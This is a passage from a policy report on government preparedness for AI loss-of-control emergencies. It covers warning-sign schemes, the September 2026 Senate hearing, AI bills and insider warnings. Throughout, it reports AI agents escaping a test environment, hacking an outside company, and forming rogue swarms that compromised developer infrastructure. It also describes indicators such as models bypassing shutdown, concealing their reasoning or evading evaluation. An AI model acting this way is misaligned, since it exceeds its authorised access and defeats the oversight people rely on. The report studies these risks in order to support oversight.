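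The simulation would have to be very good, because a capable model might notice that the replies were false and change its behaviour. Sceptics could also say that researchers had scripted the scenario to make the model misbehave. A planned demonstration would also lack the two features that Arnold and Llerena think made the July incident seem more real to many observers than earlier examples: it harmed an uninvolved company, and OpenAI is unlikely to have expected it.

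Security officials may be more alarmed by a model that can break into a power company or design a new weapon than by one that copies itself. A demonstration chosen to impress them could therefore lead to plans for stopping hackers and terrorists, but not AI that acts on its own.

### Warning signs named in advance

A cheaper suggestion is for intelligence agencies to list the signs of a loss-of-control emergency before they appear. The President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that goes to the president each morning, might describe three developments that would mean the danger was growing. If it reported six months later that two of them had happened, the president could see why that mattered without a separate explanation of AI safety, even if neither report was dramatic.

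An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that analysts name a warning sign before it appears. Suppose an official puts the chance of a serious AI emergency at 10%, and analysts name a sign that has a 60% chance of appearing within a year if the danger is real and a 15% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, the official should raise the estimate to about 31%, and a second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 64%. Now suppose nobody names a sign beforehand, and AI systems could do 20 different odd things, each with an independent 15% chance of happening in a year without any real danger. At least one would happen in 96% of such years, so an advocate who picked it out afterwards would have shown almost nothing.

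The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scheme of this kind. Its indicators include models bypassing shutdown mechanisms, concealing their reasoning or changing their behaviour to evade evaluation. The scheme has five warning levels, starting at Level 0, which means that nobody has observed any indicator. Level 1 means that indicators have appeared only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.

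The July incident would be hard to classify. It began in a controlled evaluation and ended on another company's servers, but no customer was using the agents. Level 2 seems the better choice, though an official who wanted to play the incident down could make a case for level 1. Analysts would need to agree beforehand on how to classify such cases, or people would argue about the level instead of the danger.

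A list of signs can also mislead the people who use it. In the early 1980s the KGB gave its officers abroad a list of signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, including lights left on late in government buildings. Officers reported these signs even when they thought an attack unlikely, and their reports increased the fear in Moscow. An agency ordered to look for disobedient AI agents would certainly find some, so its list should contain only signs that would be rare if the danger were small.

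The officials in RAND's European exercises wanted agreed thresholds because they didn't know when to start responding. A list of signs could provide those thresholds if each sign came with an action. For example, a government might promise to put a named official in charge of the response within 30 days and hold an exercise within six months if agents escaped from a company's test environment and attacked an outside organisation. If the White House had made that promise in June 2026, it would have had to name the official by late August and hold the exercise by January 2027.

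## Hearings, resignations and open letters as substitutes for an event

Governments rarely promise in advance to act on a warning sign, so somebody usually has to demand action after it appears. In September 2026, senators, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic and the heads of several AI companies all demanded it. No disaster had occurred, but they could all cite the July incident.

### What a hearing can do

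Congressional hearings leave a dated public record, so political scientists count them to measure attention. At a hearing, an investigator can also repeat on camera the findings of a technical report that few people have read, and senators can ask about what a company's press release left out.

Baumgartner and Jones focus on where a hearing takes place. They call any body with authority over an issue a "venue" and argue that the same problem looks different in each one. For years, a joint committee of Congress that favoured nuclear power oversaw it almost alone. Once other committees began holding hearings, critics had somewhere to testify and members asked more about safety. In later work with Jeffery Talbert, they found that committee chairs also use hearings with no bill attached to claim new subjects.

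Most hearings don't lead to a law. Committees hold thousands in each two-year Congress, but recent Congresses have each passed only a few hundred laws. The record on AI is worse. Sam Altman's testimony in May 2023 did not lead to federal licensing. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but Congress has done little about it, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

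### From the July disclosure to the Senate inquiries

Congress's first response to the July incident drew on work that began before OpenAI admitted its part. On 23 July, two days after the admission, six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a national framework for the most advanced models. Two days is too short to draft such a framework, and the bill came out of a larger legislative package, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

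The same morning, two other members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The incident probably helped both bills get noticed, but it had a clearer effect on the content of legislation a month later, when Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing models because of what had happened at Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

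The Senate inquiries became public on 10 September. Josh Hawley had sent Altman 16 questions and a request for internal documents, and wanted answers by 1 October. According to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, he called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cyber agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI told reporters that the incident was an important moment for AI safety and that it had already published a detailed account.

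Hawley's letter also quoted the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Hawley sent his letter within about a day and used the resignation to support his inquiry, according to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. The resignation seems to have added urgency to an inquiry that Hawley was already preparing, since his sixteen questions about a technical investigation probably took longer than a day to write, and he said that OpenAI's report had prompted the inquiry.

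### The hearing on 30 September

Hawley held the hearing the day before the answers were due. Altman declined to attend. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties. Five witnesses testified, none from an AI company or the government.

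| Witness | Main requests to Congress |
|---|---|
| Chris Painter, METR | More public disclosure of incidents and of what the most advanced models can do |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Independent evaluators with the same access as employees; models whose reasoning people can read |
| Paul Ohm, Georgetown University | A right for victims to sue under federal computer-crime law; strict liability for death and serious injury |
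| Kurt Gaudette, Dragos | Better powers to share information; a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Disclosure of incident logs and use of computing power; less computing power for automating AI research |

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was the most alarmed. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He also told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms of agents, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. He said METR had been free to investigate only one of the swarms. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) compares this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaurs that got out. If he is right, the best-documented AI incident so far may not be the most serious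 one of the summer.

Hobbhahn gave a reason to think that future incidents will be harder to document. When Ruben Gallego asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could no longer follow, he answered, "Minus 12 months," according to Liu. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was only partly English and that they could not fully understand.

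Senators mostly agreed that there was a problem but disagreed about what to do. Hawley's demand for liability put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. He also suspected the companies' motives. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he said that they admit their products are out of control and then ask for an exemption from competition law and the chance to write the rules themselves. Among the other Republicans, Rick Scott of Florida kept returning to competition with China, and Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked about incident reporting. The Democrats wanted mandatory standards. Company executives had signed voluntary commitments at the White House the day before, but Andy Kim doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough.

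### Why the venue matters for preparedness

The Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census held the hearing. Its parent committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA and CISA. A committee that handles disasters can call in the head of FEMA and ask what the agency would do on the first night of an emergency, while a commerce committee will naturally ask how to make a product safer.

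The senators do not seem to have used this advantage. Reports of the hearing are mostly about liability, testing and China, and no witness came from FEMA, CISA or a state emergency office. Gaudette's request for a federal contact was the only request in the table directly about emergency response. Hawley may well have used this subcommittee simply because he chaired it. Baumgartner and Jones would expect a new venue to change the questions, but that depends on who attends, and the witnesses here were AI researchers and a law professor.

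The committee has some history with preparedness. Gary Peters, its senior Democrat, co-sponsored the 2022 bill that led to RAND's assessment of catastrophic risks. The resulting law also required an exercise, and Peters or Hawley could ask whether it has covered a runaway AI agent. Asking would take one letter and would not commit anyone to regulating the industry.

### The bills that followed

Afterward, Hawley had two bills to promote. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he planned with the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. His older bill with Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control.

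By early December there were also three broader proposals, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
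| Status on 4 December | Revised version of the July bill | New bill, announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

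The July version of FRONTIER had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it.

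The sponsors of SAFE AI cite both the summer's incidents and the warnings in support of the bill. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer pointed to recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Small incidents and expert warnings can therefore lead legislators to write a serious bill, at least on regulation.

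Hearings, resignations and open letters have done much less for emergency planning. Of the three proposals, SAFE AI comes closest, by letting the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model in an emergency. Hashim and colleagues say this power would take effect almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. Even if the bill passed in January 2027, those measures would not start until mid-2028. An emergency order would be useful while the developer still controlled the model, but it would do little about a copy on a rented server that the developer didn't know about.

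Neither Jacobs's announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a federal response plan, an exercise, or an office to coordinate the response. The proposed regulator would be a new office responsible for AI, but its job would be to judge models before they do harm. The bills would move loss of control further up the six-step scale only if Congress passed them and added duties they don't seem to contain.

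Time is also short, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress after that, which would mean more hearings on AI. But Hawley would probably lose his chairmanship, and his successor might have no interest in rogue agents.

### Warnings from inside the companies

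Insiders had been warning about AI for years before the July incident. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by Altman, Dario Amodei and many leading researchers, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Governments have emergency plans for both. The comparison could have led officials to ask for an AI emergency plan too, but most took the statement as an argument about regulation.

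The warnings of 2026 were more specific. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Coxon resigned in September and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. The same month, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

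Within days of the warnings, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. Adam Schiff (2026), the California senator, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislators had to heed the experts and could not wait. He said he had been hearing about the existential threat for years, and doubted that all his colleagues had. Politicians responded faster to the warnings in September than in earlier years, probably because people could now connect the warnings to something that had happened.

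### When the source of a warning matters

A warning is good evidence of danger if the person giving it would probably not have done so had the danger been small. By this test, Coxon's deserves some weight. He gave up what was presumably a very well-paid job and criticised two of the most likely employers for someone with his skills. Kokotajlo took a larger risk in 2024 when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. He believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, though the company later said it would not take back former employees' shares.

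A personal sacrifice shows only that people mean what they say. Someone can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief, and researchers who already worry about AI are more likely both to join a safety team and to leave it in protest. Hubinger's estimate carries weight for a different reason, which is that he still works for Anthropic and so has some reason to play the danger down, though he also benefits if people think the company takes safety seriously. The 1,100 signatures show that more than a few people share the worry, but signing alongside a thousand colleagues is much safer than resigning alone.

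The chief executives are the hardest to judge. Amodei knows more about Anthropic's models than almost any official does, but his company could also gain from the slowdown he proposes, as the charge of regulatory capture implies. Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development but had not meaningfully done so. According to estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development. Cutting that to 10% would free 40% of their total computing power for customers and safety work, and would visibly slow their progress towards automated research.

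Slowing down alone would be a good test of a company's sincerity, but failing it doesn't prove bad faith. The company might lose its customers to a less careful rival, so an honest chief executive could want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to go first. Officials could look instead for smaller steps that wouldn't give rivals an advantage. A company that really fears losing control of its models should be willing to tell the government where they run, name someone who will answer the phone at night, and take part in a preparedness exercise.

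Insiders' opinions are also less useful to emergency planners than their knowledge. An official who hears an insider put the chance of extinction at 10% learns that the subject is serious but not what to put in a plan, and may conclude that planning is pointless. If an engineer told FEMA that her company had once needed nine hours to find every running copy of a model, officials could plan around that figure even if they thought her fears about extinction were absurd. Most of the public warnings of 2026 were opinions. METR's findings were closer to the engineer's kind of information, and most of the facts the senators discussed came from those findings.

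### Raising the alarm too often or too late

Advocates have to decide which incidents to press officials about. Officials may stop listening if advocates treat every case of a chatbot disobeying instructions as an emergency, but waiting for an undeniable incident may leave no time to prepare.

Advocates face a hard choice between raising alarms now and saving their credibility for later, which some invented numbers can illustrate. If officials' willingness to listen falls by a fifth each time an alarm comes to nothing, about a third of it remains after five such alarms. But if the chance of a serious AI emergency is 10% a year, an advocate who stays silent for three years to save her credibility runs a 27% risk that the emergency happens before she speaks. Which mistake is worse depends on the real values of these two rates, which nobody knows.

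Research on weather warnings gives mixed evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But in *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that unnecessary hurricane evacuations in the Carolinas had little effect on whether residents planned to leave the next time. People can follow a hurricane on television for days and see that the warning was reasonable even if the storm turns away, whereas a tornado warning gives them a few minutes and they often see no sign of a tornado.

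AI warnings share features with both. The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed were real, so nobody could accuse an advocate who mentioned them of inventing a threat. But people can't yet observe what a prediction about the end of the decade describes, and if nothing terrible has happened by 2030, they will remember who made it. So far there is little sign that people are tiring of the warnings. Americans' concern about AI has stayed level since 2023, and senators reacted more strongly to the warnings of 2026 than to earlier ones. The senators' reaction is only one episode, though, and it came soon after an unusually striking incident.

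People may also get used to a gradual change even if no one has raised a false alarm. In experiments on climate data by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people saw a larger change when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed winter temperatures. An annual statement of whether an AI agent had attacked an outside organisation might similarly alarm officials more than a slowly rising test score.

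Advocates could also vary what they ask for rather than how urgently they ask. A small incident can justify a small request, such as an entry in a shared database or a list of night-time contacts, without embarrassing anyone if the danger turns out to be minor. Advocates could save requests for money, emergency powers and a national exercise for incidents like the one in July. Most people who pressed Congress that autumn asked for new rules on the whole industry, which even a large incident might not be enough to justify. Hardly anyone asked for the contact list, which would have been much easier to get.
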